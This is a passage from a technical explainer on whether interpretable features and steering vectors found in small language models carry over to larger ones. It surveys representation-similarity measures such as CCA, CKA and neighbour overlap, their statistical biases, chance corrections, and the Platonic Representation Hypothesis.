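# Whether interpretable features and steering vectors transfer across model sizes

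## What would it mean for a feature or steering vector to transfer between model sizes?

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. In language models, much of this work involves finding internal structures that a person can name, such as a pattern of numbers that appears when the text is in French, or a vector that makes a chat model refuse harmless requests when a researcher adds it to the model's internal state. Much of the detailed work has used small models, and the question of transfer across model sizes is whether its findings hold in larger ones. The word "transfer" covers claims of very different strength.

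In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) deliberately started with small models. They analyzed transformers (the architecture behind most current language models) with at most two layers, when GPT-3 had 96, hoping to find patterns that would later apply to larger models. Many other researchers then kept to small models because of cost and secrecy. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) reviewed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 still studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Better open models existed by then, but a model with 530 billion parameters needed about a terabyte of GPU memory, and commercial developers did not let outsiders see their models' activations, the values of the internal state on a given input.

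Those figures are from 2024, but the situation has not reversed since. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, still reports that much of the detailed literature covers small and mid-sized models and narrow tasks, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review, describes it as uncertain whether techniques from smaller models transfer to frontier systems. If they do, researchers can do the slow work once, on a small model; otherwise, much of what the field knows applies only to small models.

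### Width and depth

A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each one. Elhage and colleagues call this list the residual stream. Every layer reads from it through a matrix multiplication, computes something, and adds the result back:

h(after the layer) = h + F(h)

Here h is the state before the layer and F is what the layer computes. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so early layers can pass results to much later ones.

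A model's width is the number of entries in the list, and its depth is the number of layers. In the Gemma 2 family of open models, the 2B model has a width of 2,304 and a depth of 26, the 9B model 3,584 and 42, and the 27B model 4,608 and 46 (Google DeepMind, *Gemma 2*, 2024).

A vector from Gemma-2-2B can't be added directly to the state of Gemma-2-9B, because the larger state has 1,280 more entries. Padding the vector with zeros would make the addition possible but not meaningful, because entry 17 in one model has no particular relation to entry 17 in the other. Depth causes a milder version of this problem, because layer 20 is about three quarters of the way through the 2B model but not quite halfway through the 9B. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025), which studies transferring vectors between these two models, therefore pairs layers at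 a similar fraction of the depth.

### Features, and the tools for finding them

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that a feature's strength should predict whether the concept is present, and that changing the feature should change the behaviour associated with the concept. Most research treats a feature as a direction in activation space. If φ is the direction for "this text is in French" and h is the model's activation, then the projection φ·h is a single number that measures how strongly the model represents the current text as French. Treating features as single directions is an approximation, since some spread over several dimensions or lie along curves.

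A space of 2,304 dimensions can hold only 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are almost perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that when features are sparse, meaning each one is rarely active, small networks use such directions to store more features than they have dimensions, with some interference between features. This is called superposition. It would explain why single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, although superposition in large models remains a hypothesis.

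To look for features that overlap like this, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. The SAE approximates an activation h as h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the dictionary and z is a list of strengths, nearly all zero. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of z. The dictionaries that Bello and colleagues compare hold 16,384 directions each, for activations of 2,304 numbers in one model and 3,584 in the other.

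A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained on labelled examples to read only one property from a model's activations. Probes can detect information that is in the activations but that the model never uses, a known weakness that matters a good deal for transfer.

A circuit is a set of model components and connections that together carry out a task. The components are typically attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) give the standard example, in which a model should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To test a proposed circuit, they run the model on this sentence but replace everything outside the circuit with activations from a version in which Mary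 gives the drink. If the model still predicts "Mary", the circuit is faithful to the behaviour, even if it contains under 5% of the model's connections.

### Steering by difference of means

A steering vector goes the other way, from a direction to a change in behaviour. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced the basic recipe in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023): run the model on two contrasting prompts, one about love and one about hate for example, record the residual stream at some layer each time, and subtract. One pair of prompts gives a noisy vector. Contrastive activation addition, which *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes as the generalisation to many pairs, averages over them:

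v = mean(h on positive prompts) − mean(h on negative prompts)

The researcher usually reads h at the last token of each prompt. To steer, she then changes the state at every token while the model writes:

h′ = h + α · v/|v|

Dividing by the length |v| makes the strength α comparable between vectors, and a negative α pushes the model towards the opposite behaviour. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) computes a refusal vector by subtracting the mean state over 128 harmless instructions from the mean state over 128 harmful ones. Adding this vector to the state makes a chat model refuse harmless requests.

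The subtraction removes whatever the two sets of prompts have in common and keeps everything else. If the positive prompts are also longer, or differ in syntax or answer format, the vector includes those differences too, as *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns. Steering is also unreliable within a single model. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that its success depends on factors including the concept, prompt template, dataset and layer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering is more likely to succeed when the differences from individual pairs point in a similar direction to their mean. A vector that has no effect in a larger model is therefore weak evidence that the larger model lacks the feature, since the prompts may have been poor or the layer wrong. The natural check is whether a vector built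 in the larger model works better.

### The same information in different coordinates

To read an activation, a researcher has to choose a set of directions to read it along, which we will call the interpretive basis. It might be the neurons of a feed-forward block, the principal components (the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most), or the dictionary of an SAE.

Neurons are a natural choice of axes inside a feed-forward block because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. The residual stream has no such axes. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with word embeddings. Multiplying the embedding by any invertible matrix, and the weights that follow by its inverse, changes the coordinates but leaves the model's behavior the same.

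Two dimensions are enough to see what this does to a steering vector. Suppose model A stores "French" along (1, 0) and "polite" along (0, 1). A text with French at strength 2 and politeness at strength 1 gives the state (2, 1). Model B is the same model after a rotation, with "French" along (0.6, 0.8) and "polite" along (−0.8, 0.6). The same text now gives

2 · (0.6, 0.8) + 1 · (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.4, 2.2).

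None of the entries match, but no information is missing. Projecting (0.4, 2.2) onto B's French direction gives 0.24 + 1.76 = 2, and projecting it onto B's polite direction gives 1.

If we copy A's French vector, (1, 0), straight into B, it equals 0.6 times B's French vector minus 0.8 times B's polite vector. Adding it therefore makes the text somewhat more French and much ruder. The copied vector has the right length and number of entries, but it points in the wrong direction. Applying the rotation to (1, 0) gives the correct vector, (0.6, 0.8).

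Real models of different sizes are not exact rotations of each other. They have different widths and start from different random weights, and the larger one may represent features that the smaller one has no room for. But nothing in the architecture ties their coordinates to each other, so comparing them coordinate by coordinate won't work. Principal components and SAE dictionaries partly solve this, since both are derived from the activations and rotate with them, but they don't show which component or feature in one model matches which in the other. Principal components also have to be perpendicular and cannot outnumber the dimensions, so when features are in superposition, a single component will tend to mix several of them.

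### Existence, translation and prediction

The weakest sense of "transfer" is existence, meaning that the larger model has a counterpart of a feature found in the smaller one. The more general thesis that networks trained on similar data learn the same features or circuits is called universality. Testing for a counterpart requires activations from both models but no map between them. The researcher looks for the feature independently in the larger model, using an SAE or probe built for that model, and checks that it responds to the same inputs and that intervening on it has the same effect.

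What counts as a counterpart depends on the level of description. Barez and colleagues distinguish convergence of algorithms from convergence of representations, and consider the evidence better for algorithms. For instance, Tigges and colleagues found that the algorithm models use for the John-and-Mary task tends to recur across model sizes, while the size of the circuit changes.

Without the second half of that test, the intervention, a study can't rule out that two models share information neither of them uses. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) trained probes on one model's activations to predict whether its answer would be correct, then applied them to other models. The probes were right 66% of the time, against 55% with shuffled labels. But removing the directions that carried this information changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' predictions. This evidence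 is limited, because always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 62.9%, and a probe this weak may have found only a small part of the information the models contain about their own correctness.

Translation is a stronger claim. It holds that a map, fitted on activations of both models, carries the direction from the source model (where somebody found it) into the target model (where it has to work). Bello and colleagues conjecture that an affine map, a matrix multiplication plus a constant, is enough when two models share a tokenizer and training data. The test is to carry the vector over, steer with it, and compare it with the target's native vector, the one built from the target's own activations. Armstrong and colleagues express the outcome as recovery:

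R = (E_carried − E_0) / (E_native − E_0)

where E is the size of the effect and E_0 its value with no intervention. Say a target model refuses 5% of harmless requests by default, 95% under its native vector and 50% under the carried one. Recovery is then 45/90, or one half.

A transferred vector's measured effect means little without controls, since adding a large enough vector in any direction can disrupt a model's behavior. Armstrong and colleagues use three controls: random directions, random directions perpendicular to the native vector, and random source directions sent through a fitted map. If these do as well as the transferred vector, the map has not transferred the source vector's specific effect.

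Both models may have a refusal direction even if the map between them fails to translate it, for example because the texts used to fit the map never made either model's state vary along that direction. A successful translation is also only partial evidence that the larger model has the feature. It shows that steering the larger model along some direction produces the behaviour, but does not establish that the model relies on that direction without steering.

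Small models would be most useful if transfer allowed prediction, which means learning something about the large model from the small one without access to the large model's activations. Even perfect translation does not allow this, because fitting the map requires running the large model and recording its activations. Armstrong and colleagues note that models available only through an API do not give that access, and that anyone who has it can also find the refusal direction in the large model directly.

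To test whether features in a small model predict those in a larger one, researchers have to state their predictions before examining the larger model, then count both hits and misses. Otherwise, they can too easily mistake evidence that some features exist in both models for successful prediction. A researcher who already knows what to look for in the larger model will report the features that turned up, but a list of matches doesn't show how many of the small model's features have no counterpart, or which features only the larger model has.

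We can predict some properties of a larger model from a small one without translating vectors between them. The small model might show that a refusal direction should exist, roughly how deep in the network it should lie, or how strongly it should act, none of which depends on coordinates. But nobody could predict the vector's 3,584 entries from the small model alone, because rotating the larger model's residual stream would change them without changing the model's behaviour.

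## How can two networks of different width be compared?

The usual measures all work without matching coordinates between the networks. The researcher runs both models on the same n inputs and stores their activations in two matrices, X (n × d₁) and Y (n × d₂). Row i of each matrix is one model's state on input i, so the rows correspond even though the matrices differ in width. She then centres each matrix by subtracting its column means, which removes any constant offset.

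Canonical correlations and principal angles compare what a linear probe could read out of each model. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) and nearest-neighbour overlap compare which inputs lie close together in each model. The same pair of models can therefore score near 1 on one measure and near 0 on another.

### Canonical correlations and principal angles

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, describe a neuron by the list of its outputs on the n inputs, which is a vector in n-dimensional space. A layer is then the subspace that its neurons' vectors span. This subspace contains every vector of outputs that a linear readout of the layer could produce on those inputs. Layers of width 2,304 and 3,584 are both subspaces of the same n-dimensional space, so we can measure the angles between them.

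Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) starts from the pair of directions, w in one model and u in the other, whose readouts Xw and Yu correlate most strongly across the inputs. That correlation is ρ₁. The next pair gives ρ₂, under the condition that its readouts are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and so on until the narrower model runs out of dimensions. All the correlations also come out of one matrix product. If the columns of Qx are an orthonormal basis for the span of X's columns, and Qy is the same for Y, then

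ρ₁, ρ₂, … = the singular values of QxᵀQy

and these are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. An angle of zero means that both models contain exactly the same readout. At 90 degrees, a readout of one model is uncorrelated with everything in the other. To get a single score, researchers average ρ or ρ² over the dimensions of the narrower model.

Multiplying X by any invertible matrix, whether it rotates the coordinates or stretches one of them a thousandfold, leaves the span of X's columns unchanged, so it changes none of these numbers. A score near 1 therefore means that, on these inputs, linear readouts of the wider model can reproduce nearly every linear readout of the narrower one. The score does not measure how strongly either model represents them.

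Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gives a direction along which the activations barely vary, even one that contains only noise, as much weight as the direction along which they vary most. To address this, Raghu and colleagues' singular vector CCA (SVCCA) keeps only enough principal components of each layer to explain 99% of its variance, then runs CCA on those and averages the correlations. The discarded directions often matter little for the task. In an image classifier with a layer of 512 neurons, 25 of the directions that SVCCA picked out gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer. A variant, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), keeps all the directions and gives more weight to those that account for more of the activations.

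### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, start instead from the similarities between inputs. The matrix XXᵀ is an n-by-n table whose entry (i, j) is the dot product of the model's states on inputs i and j. Y has a table of the same size. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, if we treat each as one long vector, and it simplifies to

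CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. Replacing the dot product with another similarity function gives nonlinear versions, but Kornblith and colleagues found that these mostly behaved like the linear one.

Rotating either model's activations, or rescaling them all by the same factor, leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching a single direction changes it. Kornblith and colleagues want this sensitivity because gradient descent learns fastest along directions of large variance, and because networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar large principal components.

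Their decomposition of the formula shows how much scale matters. Let λᵢ be the variance along the i-th principal component of X, up to a constant, and uᵢ the unit-length list of the inputs' scores on that component. Let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same for Y. Then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² · √Σⱼμⱼ²)

The average squared canonical correlation uses the same sum as CKA without the weights λᵢμⱼ, divided by the smaller width. In CKA, if both models share a component that has 1% of the variance of their largest one, that match counts for one ten-thousandth as much as a match between the largest components. So a high CKA means that the models' largest components arrange the inputs in much the same way, but it reveals little about the smaller ones.

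### Nearest-neighbour overlap

For each input, the researcher finds the k inputs whose states lie closest to it in the first model, does the same in the second model, and takes the share of neighbours that appear in both lists. The average over inputs is the score:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nx(i) ∩ Ny(i)| / k

Here Nx(i) and Ny(i) are the two lists. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) uses k = 10, and Usama and Chang use k = 5.

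The result depends only on the ranking of distances around each input, so rotation, uniform scaling and moving two distant clusters further apart don't change it. A high overlap shows that inputs have mostly the same nearest neighbours in both models, but the overall layouts may still differ, and there may be no linear map that turns one model's activations into the other's. A hybrid measure called CKNNA computes CKA using only pairs of inputs that are neighbours in both models. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives the formula.

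### An example with four inputs

Take four texts in this order: polite French, rude French, polite English and rude English. Model A has a width of 1 and represents only the language. Model B has a width of 2 and also represents politeness, with strength b:

X = (1, 1, −1, −1)

Y = the columns (1, 1, −1, −1) and b·(1, −1, 1, −1)

All the columns already have mean zero. X's product with Y's first column is 4, and with the second it is b·(1 − 1 − 1 + 1) = 0, so ‖YᵀX‖² = 16. XᵀX is the single number 4. YᵀY has 4 and 4b² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is 4√(1 + b⁴). That gives

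CKA = 16 / (4 · 4√(1 + b⁴)) = 1/√(1 + b⁴)

For the principal angle, we scale the columns to length 1, which removes b. Qx then equals the first column of Qy and is perpendicular to the second, so QxᵀQy = (1, 0). Its only singular value is 1, so the angle is zero for every b.

In model A, the two French texts have identical states, so each is the other's nearest neighbour. In model B, they are 2b apart, while the two polite texts are 2 apart. The nearest neighbours are therefore the same in both models when b is below 1 and different when b is above 1.

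| Strength of politeness, b | Politeness as a share of B's variance | CKA | Principal angle | Neighbour overlap (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.99995 | 0° | 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.707 | 0° | tie |
| 3 | 90% | 0.11 | 0° | 0 |

At b = 0.1, every measure gives a perfect or almost perfect score, even though A doesn't represent politeness. The difference-of-means steering vector for politeness is zero in A and (0, 0.2) in B. B's vector becomes (0, 1) when scaled to length 1, so it is as usable as any other. A concept can account for very little of the variance and still steer the model well, but the CKA score is almost the same whether or not such a concept is present.

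At b = 3, CKA is wrong in the opposite direction. It has dropped to 0.11, although B still contains everything that A contains, including an exact counterpart of A's French vector. The principal angle correctly reflects this, but it is zero in every row because it only tests whether the narrower model's content also exists in the wider one. Linear regression can test both directions. B's activations predict A's perfectly, while A's explain only 1/(1 + b²) of B's variance, or 99%, 50% and 10% in the three rows.

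The value of b also depends on the inputs. If nearly all the texts in a sample are polite, politeness will have little variance even in a model that represents it strongly. A researcher who wants to know whether two chat models share a refusal direction should therefore include prompts that the models refuse.

### Tests against what the networks do

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a simple check. If two networks have the same architecture and differ only in their random starting weights, then the layer most similar to layer 5 of one should be layer 5 of the other. They trained ten image classifiers and counted how often each measure identified the right layer. Linear CKA was right 99.3% of the time, SVCCA at most 15.1%, and CCA 1.4% with average correlations and 10.6% with squared ones. This result was a major reason CKA became the standard measure. The gap was far smaller in transformers,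 where all the measures passed the test.

Matching layers is a coarse task, though, since neighbouring layers may differ mainly in their largest components. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) asked whether a measure responds to changes that affect what a probe can read and stays stable under changes that don't. They used BERT, an early transformer language model with 12 layers of width 768.

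One stability test compared pairs of BERT models trained from different random seeds. PWCCA did badly, placing layer 7 of one model further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer in its own network, including the first and last. CKA could distinguish layer 7 in the second network from layers 4 and 10 in the first.

For sensitivity they took the last layer and deleted its principal components one by one, starting with the smallest, while a linear probe tried to read the sentiment of movie reviews. They counted a change as detectable once the distance from the original layer exceeded the typical distance between two random seeds. The comparison includes a third measure, orthogonal Procrustes distance. After scaling both centred matrices to a Frobenius norm of 1, it is the squared distance that remains after the best possible rotation of one onto the other:

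d = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖YᵀX‖∗

where ‖ ‖∗ is the sum of the singular values. (If the widths differ, this amounts to padding the narrower matrix with zeros before rotating it.)

| Measure | Share of components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then, from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would have scored 50%, so the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing by the time CKA detected the missing components. Only about 23 of the 768 components remained at that point.

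Ding and colleagues attribute this to the powers in the formulas, and the four-text example shows the same effect. For small b, the Procrustes distance between A and B is about b², while CKA falls short of 1 by about b⁴/2. At b = 0.1, these are 0.01 and 0.00005. Procrustes distance also becomes less sensitive to a component as it shrinks, but much more slowly than CKA does.

Ding and colleagues then quantified the test. They collected many versions of a representation, measured how far each one's probe or task accuracy differed from the best version's, and checked whether the similarity measures ranked the versions in the same order. When they varied how many components were deleted, the rank correlation was 0.87 for PWCCA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.75 for CKA. When they varied the layer, CKA did best, with 0.88 on one language task against 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.76 for PWCCA. Procrustes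 was always close to the best measure, which is their main argument for it.

None of the measures did well on the hardest language tests. Ding and colleagues trained 100 smaller BERT models with different seeds and tested them on unusual sentences involving antonyms or numbers. Accuracy varied widely between models, but the rank correlations were at most 0.24 for antonyms and 0.12 for numbers. Even the better measures can therefore miss differences that strongly affect behaviour.

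### Changing CKA by moving a few points

CKA can also be low for networks that do the same thing. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, copy a set of activations, leave a subset S of the inputs where it is, and move all the others a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy tends to

ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖mean of S‖² / mean(‖x‖²) · √D

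Here ρ is the share of inputs in S (at most one half), and D is the effective number of dimensions, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are again the variances along the principal components. For neural networks this limit is usually small. A large enough shift dominates the copy's variance, so the similarity table shows little except which inputs moved.

The four-text example is a special case. Going from A to B moves the two rude texts away from the two polite ones along a new axis. S consists of the polite texts, whose mean in A is zero because one is French and the other English. The formula therefore gives a limit of zero, which matches the example, where 1/√(1 + b⁴) goes to zero as b grows.

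The next layer of a network may not respond to such a shift if its weights are perpendicular to the direction of movement. Davari and colleagues demonstrated this with the activations of 10,000 images in the last hidden layer of a classifier. They moved some of the activations in a direction that crossed no class boundaries. CKA fell to about zero, but the same linear classifier still sorted both the original and the shifted activations with over 90% accuracy. Moving the activation of a single image out of tens of thousands could also lower CKA, although it had to move much farther. This sensitivity matters in practice because earlier work had traced a block pattern in the CKA maps of large image models to a few dominant inputs.

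They also manipulated CKA by retraining a classifier to keep its outputs while matching a CKA map they chose. A CKA map is the table of scores between all pairs of a network's layers. They could make every layer look similar to every other, or make the map show a Christmas tree, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to around 85.5%. They used the same method to make networks two to five times wider than a baseline match the baseline's map, with little change in accuracy.

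Nobody trains language models to fool CKA, and Davari and colleagues say that these transformations may never arise in many applications. They recommend reporting several measures together and saying what kind of similarity each one measures. For comparisons between model sizes, it would also make sense to recompute CKA without the inputs that have the largest activations. A large change in the score would show that it depended heavily on those inputs.

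### Too few inputs

Even a measure that suits the question can give a high score for no reason other than a small sample. Suppose we compare Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on 4,000 inputs. Their activations span subspaces of up to 2,304 and 3,584 dimensions, inside a space of 4,000. Two such subspaces must share at least

2,304 + 3,584 − 4,000 = 1,888

dimensions, whatever the models learned. At least 1,888 of the 2,304 canonical correlations are then exactly 1, and their average is at least 0.82. We would get the same result if we paired one model's activations on a text with the other's activations on a different text.

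With 3,584 inputs or fewer, the larger model's activations can span the entire space, and every correlation is 1. Kornblith and colleagues prove that every measure of this type has this problem. If X and Y both have n linearly independent rows and at least n columns, we can add rows to each until it is a square, invertible matrix. Multiplying by some invertible matrix then turns one square matrix into the other, and therefore X into Y. Any measure that is unaffected by such a multiplication gives X and Y the same score against every third network, even if Y consists of random numbers.

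Using more inputs reduces the correlation between unrelated models, but slowly. On average, a fraction d₂/n of the squared length of a random direction in n-dimensional space lies in a given d₂-dimensional subspace. With n inputs, the average squared canonical correlation between two unrelated models is therefore about d₂/n. In the Gemma example, this is 0.90 with 4,000 inputs and 0.036 with 100,000, and getting it below 0.05 takes more than 70,000. Reducing the number of dimensions first, as SVCCA does, means fewer inputs are needed.

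CKA remains usable with fewer inputs than dimensions, but it too has a chance level well above zero. Gröger and colleagues show that for unrelated activations it grows roughly as d/n, because thousands of tiny accidental correlations all enter the sum with a positive sign. For pure noise of the two Gemma widths, the expected CKA is about

√(d₁d₂ / ((n + d₁)(n + d₂)))

or 0.42 with 4,000 inputs. Real activations have most of their variance in far fewer directions, which brings the figure down, by an amount that differs between models. The bias is particularly awkward for studies of scale, since at a fixed number of inputs wider models will look more alike just because they are wider. Usama and Chang, for example, compute CKA on 800 problems, fewer than the width of either Gemma 2 model in their sample, so chance probably contributes to their scores.

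Neighbour overlap is much less affected by width. For unrelated models, its expected value with k neighbours and n inputs is k/(n − 1), whatever the networks' widths. With ten neighbours and 4,000 inputs, that is 0.0025.

### Correcting for chance

One remedy is to use a less biased estimator. The numerator of CKA and both parts of its denominator are estimates of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), and the usual estimates are too high in small samples. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) replaces them with unbiased estimates so that the score no longer depends on the batch size. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) tested a similar correction on random matrices with 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA depended strongly on the number of columns, while the debiased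 version correctly showed no similarity at any width. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports a debiased CKA of at most 0.00054 between deliberately mismatched samples, with 25,000 samples and widths of 1,024 and 2,048.

The correction is imperfect because CKA is a ratio and, as *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) points out, has no unbiased estimator even if each of its parts does. That paper proposes an unnormalised distance that proved more accurate on small samples. The distance has a drawback for comparing model sizes because it also counts differences in the overall scale of the activations, which reveal little about what the models represent.

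Subsampling neurons produces an error of the opposite sign. According to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), CKA corrected only for the number of inputs is too low when few neurons are recorded, and can be near zero even for perfectly aligned representations. This mostly affects neuroscientists, who can't record a whole brain. Researchers studying an open language model can avoid this error by using every coordinate.

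Gröger and colleagues propose a more general remedy, which works for any similarity measure. It compares the score with the scores of shuffled data:

1. Compute the score s on the correctly paired inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each state in the first model now has a partner from a random input, and compute the score again. Repeat this, say, 200 times.
3. Sort all 201 scores and take the 191st from the bottom as the threshold τ. Unrelated models would exceed it at most 5% of the time.
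4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

If the raw CKA is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.42, the calibrated score is (0.60 − 0.42)/(1 − 0.42) = 0.31. Gröger and colleagues tested this calibration on pairs of independent random matrices with 128 to 4,096 rows and 128 to 2,048 columns. The raw scores rose with the ratio of columns to rows, while the calibrated scores stayed at zero. For CKA, the results closely matched those of the analytical corrections.

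Shuffling also corrects a bias that grows with the number of layers compared. Nobody knows in advance which layers correspond, so researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. For Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B that means 26 × 42 = 1,092 pairs, and the highest of 1,092 chance scores will be well above the average. In simulations with unrelated networks, the raw maximum was clearly higher for 128 layers than for 2. Calibrating each pair separately does not remove this bias. The researcher has to apply the same shuffle to all layers, record the maximum, repeat this with new shuffles, and compare the real maximum with the shuffled ones. Gröger and colleagues found that this procedure removed most of a reported trend with scale in CKA but left the trend in neighbour overlap intact. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*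 (2026) has since adopted the same procedure.

The guarantee assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. In *The Platonic Brain* (2026), which compares models of brain recordings, the inputs follow each other in time. Neighbouring rows therefore resemble each other, and a plain shuffle sets the threshold too low. The paper instead shifts one whole sequence relative to the other, which preserves the order within each. Tokens from a single document are also dependent, so a study that takes many tokens from each document should keep them together when it shuffles.

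Beating the shuffled baseline shows only that the two models respond to the same inputs in related ways, which could be true merely because both respond to the length of the text or to its last word. Untrained networks are a tougher baseline because they have the same architecture and receive the same inputs but have learned nothing. In Usama and Chang's experiments, randomly initialised language models had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, against 0.612 for trained ones. By that standard, a score of 0.8 between two trained models would be unremarkable. Davari and colleagues similarly found that, in the early layers of image classifiers, a trained network had fairly high CKA with an untrained one even though their filters looked nothing alike. Gröger and colleagues also mention using regression to remove the similarity that comes from the inputs themselves.

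None of these corrections makes CKA more sensitive to a small component. For a particular steering vector, a more direct approach is to transfer it to the other model and see if it works, which is how Armstrong and colleagues measure similarity. The general measures are more useful for choosing which layers to pair, or for checking whether two models are similar enough for a transfer to be worth trying.

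## Do representations become more alike as models grow?

The earliest evidence comes from image classifiers. Kornblith and colleagues trained networks of different widths on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found that the CKA between networks of the same width approached 1 as the width increased. Early layers approached 1 at smaller widths than later layers did. But networks generally resembled others of their own width more than they resembled the widest network in the study, which is less encouraging for applying findings from a narrow model to a wide one. Part of the rise in CKA may be an artefact, since the ordinary CKA score expected by chance rises with width.

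However, *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* found that a long run of consecutive layers in larger networks had nearly identical representations, a pattern it calls block structure. The paper compared residual networks, image classifiers whose layers add to a running state as a transformer's do, at up to ten times the standard width and up to 224 layers deep. A single principal component accounted for most of the variance in the block's layers, and each layer passed it on to the next. Removing that component from the activations made the block almost disappear from the CKA map. Linear probes for the image's class improved little within the block, and deleting some of its layers barely reduced accuracy.

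Large networks trained from different random seeds all had such a block, but the representations inside it were unique to each network. Outside the block, layers at the same proportional depth did resemble each other, even between architectures. Growth therefore made part of the network harder to compare with other networks. Whether a block formed depended on the network's size relative to the amount of training data, since narrower networks also developed one when trained on fewer images. Language models are trained on far more data for their size than these classifiers were, so they may not have the same problem.

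### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the much more general claim that neural networks trained with different data, objectives and even kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, images and text are shadows of the same world.

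To test this, Huh and colleagues grouped 78 vision models by their performance on transfer tasks and measured the neighbour overlap within each group. Models that solved more tasks were more alike. The team then compared language models with vision models on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision model received the pictures and the language model received the captions. The score is the share of a picture's ten nearest neighbours whose captions are also among the ten nearest to that picture's caption. Language models that predicted text better scored higher, and the relationship was roughly linear. The highest score was only 0.16, where chance would give 0.01 and perfect agreement would give 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

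They suggest three reasons why growth would make models more alike:

- Each additional task rules out some representations, so a model that has to solve many tasks has fewer to choose from.
- If some representation is best for the training objective, large models can get close to it, while small ones have to settle for approximations that may differ from each other.
- Deep networks favour simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this bias to strengthen with size. Extra capacity would then not lead each model to its own complicated solution.

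These are arguments rather than experimental results, but they also give a mathematical example in which convergence is exact. Imagine a world of discrete events, each of which produces exactly one picture and one caption. A model learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time or were drawn at random. The best solution gives observations a and b vectors f(a) and f(b) such that

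f(a)·f(b) = log[ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur close together. Because pictures and captions correspond one to one, these probabilities are the same for both, and so is the table of dot products. After centring, one model's activations are then a rotation of the other's (with zeros added if the widths differ). If real models were like this, translating a steering vector between them would be easy.

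Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and no picture can convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from Huh and colleagues. They expect such differences in information to limit how closely representations can align, and say this limit may or may not matter in practice.

### Stricter tests of the trend

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of vision and language models, using their calibration for width and layer choice. The correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry. They regard this as a refinement of the original hypothesis.

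*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper adds a global measure that also ignores distances. For each model it finds the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counts the links that both trees contain. This overlap also rose with capability after calibration. The paper then gives each shared link a weight that depends on how well the models agree about its length:

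w = exp(−|log(d₁/d₂)| / τ)

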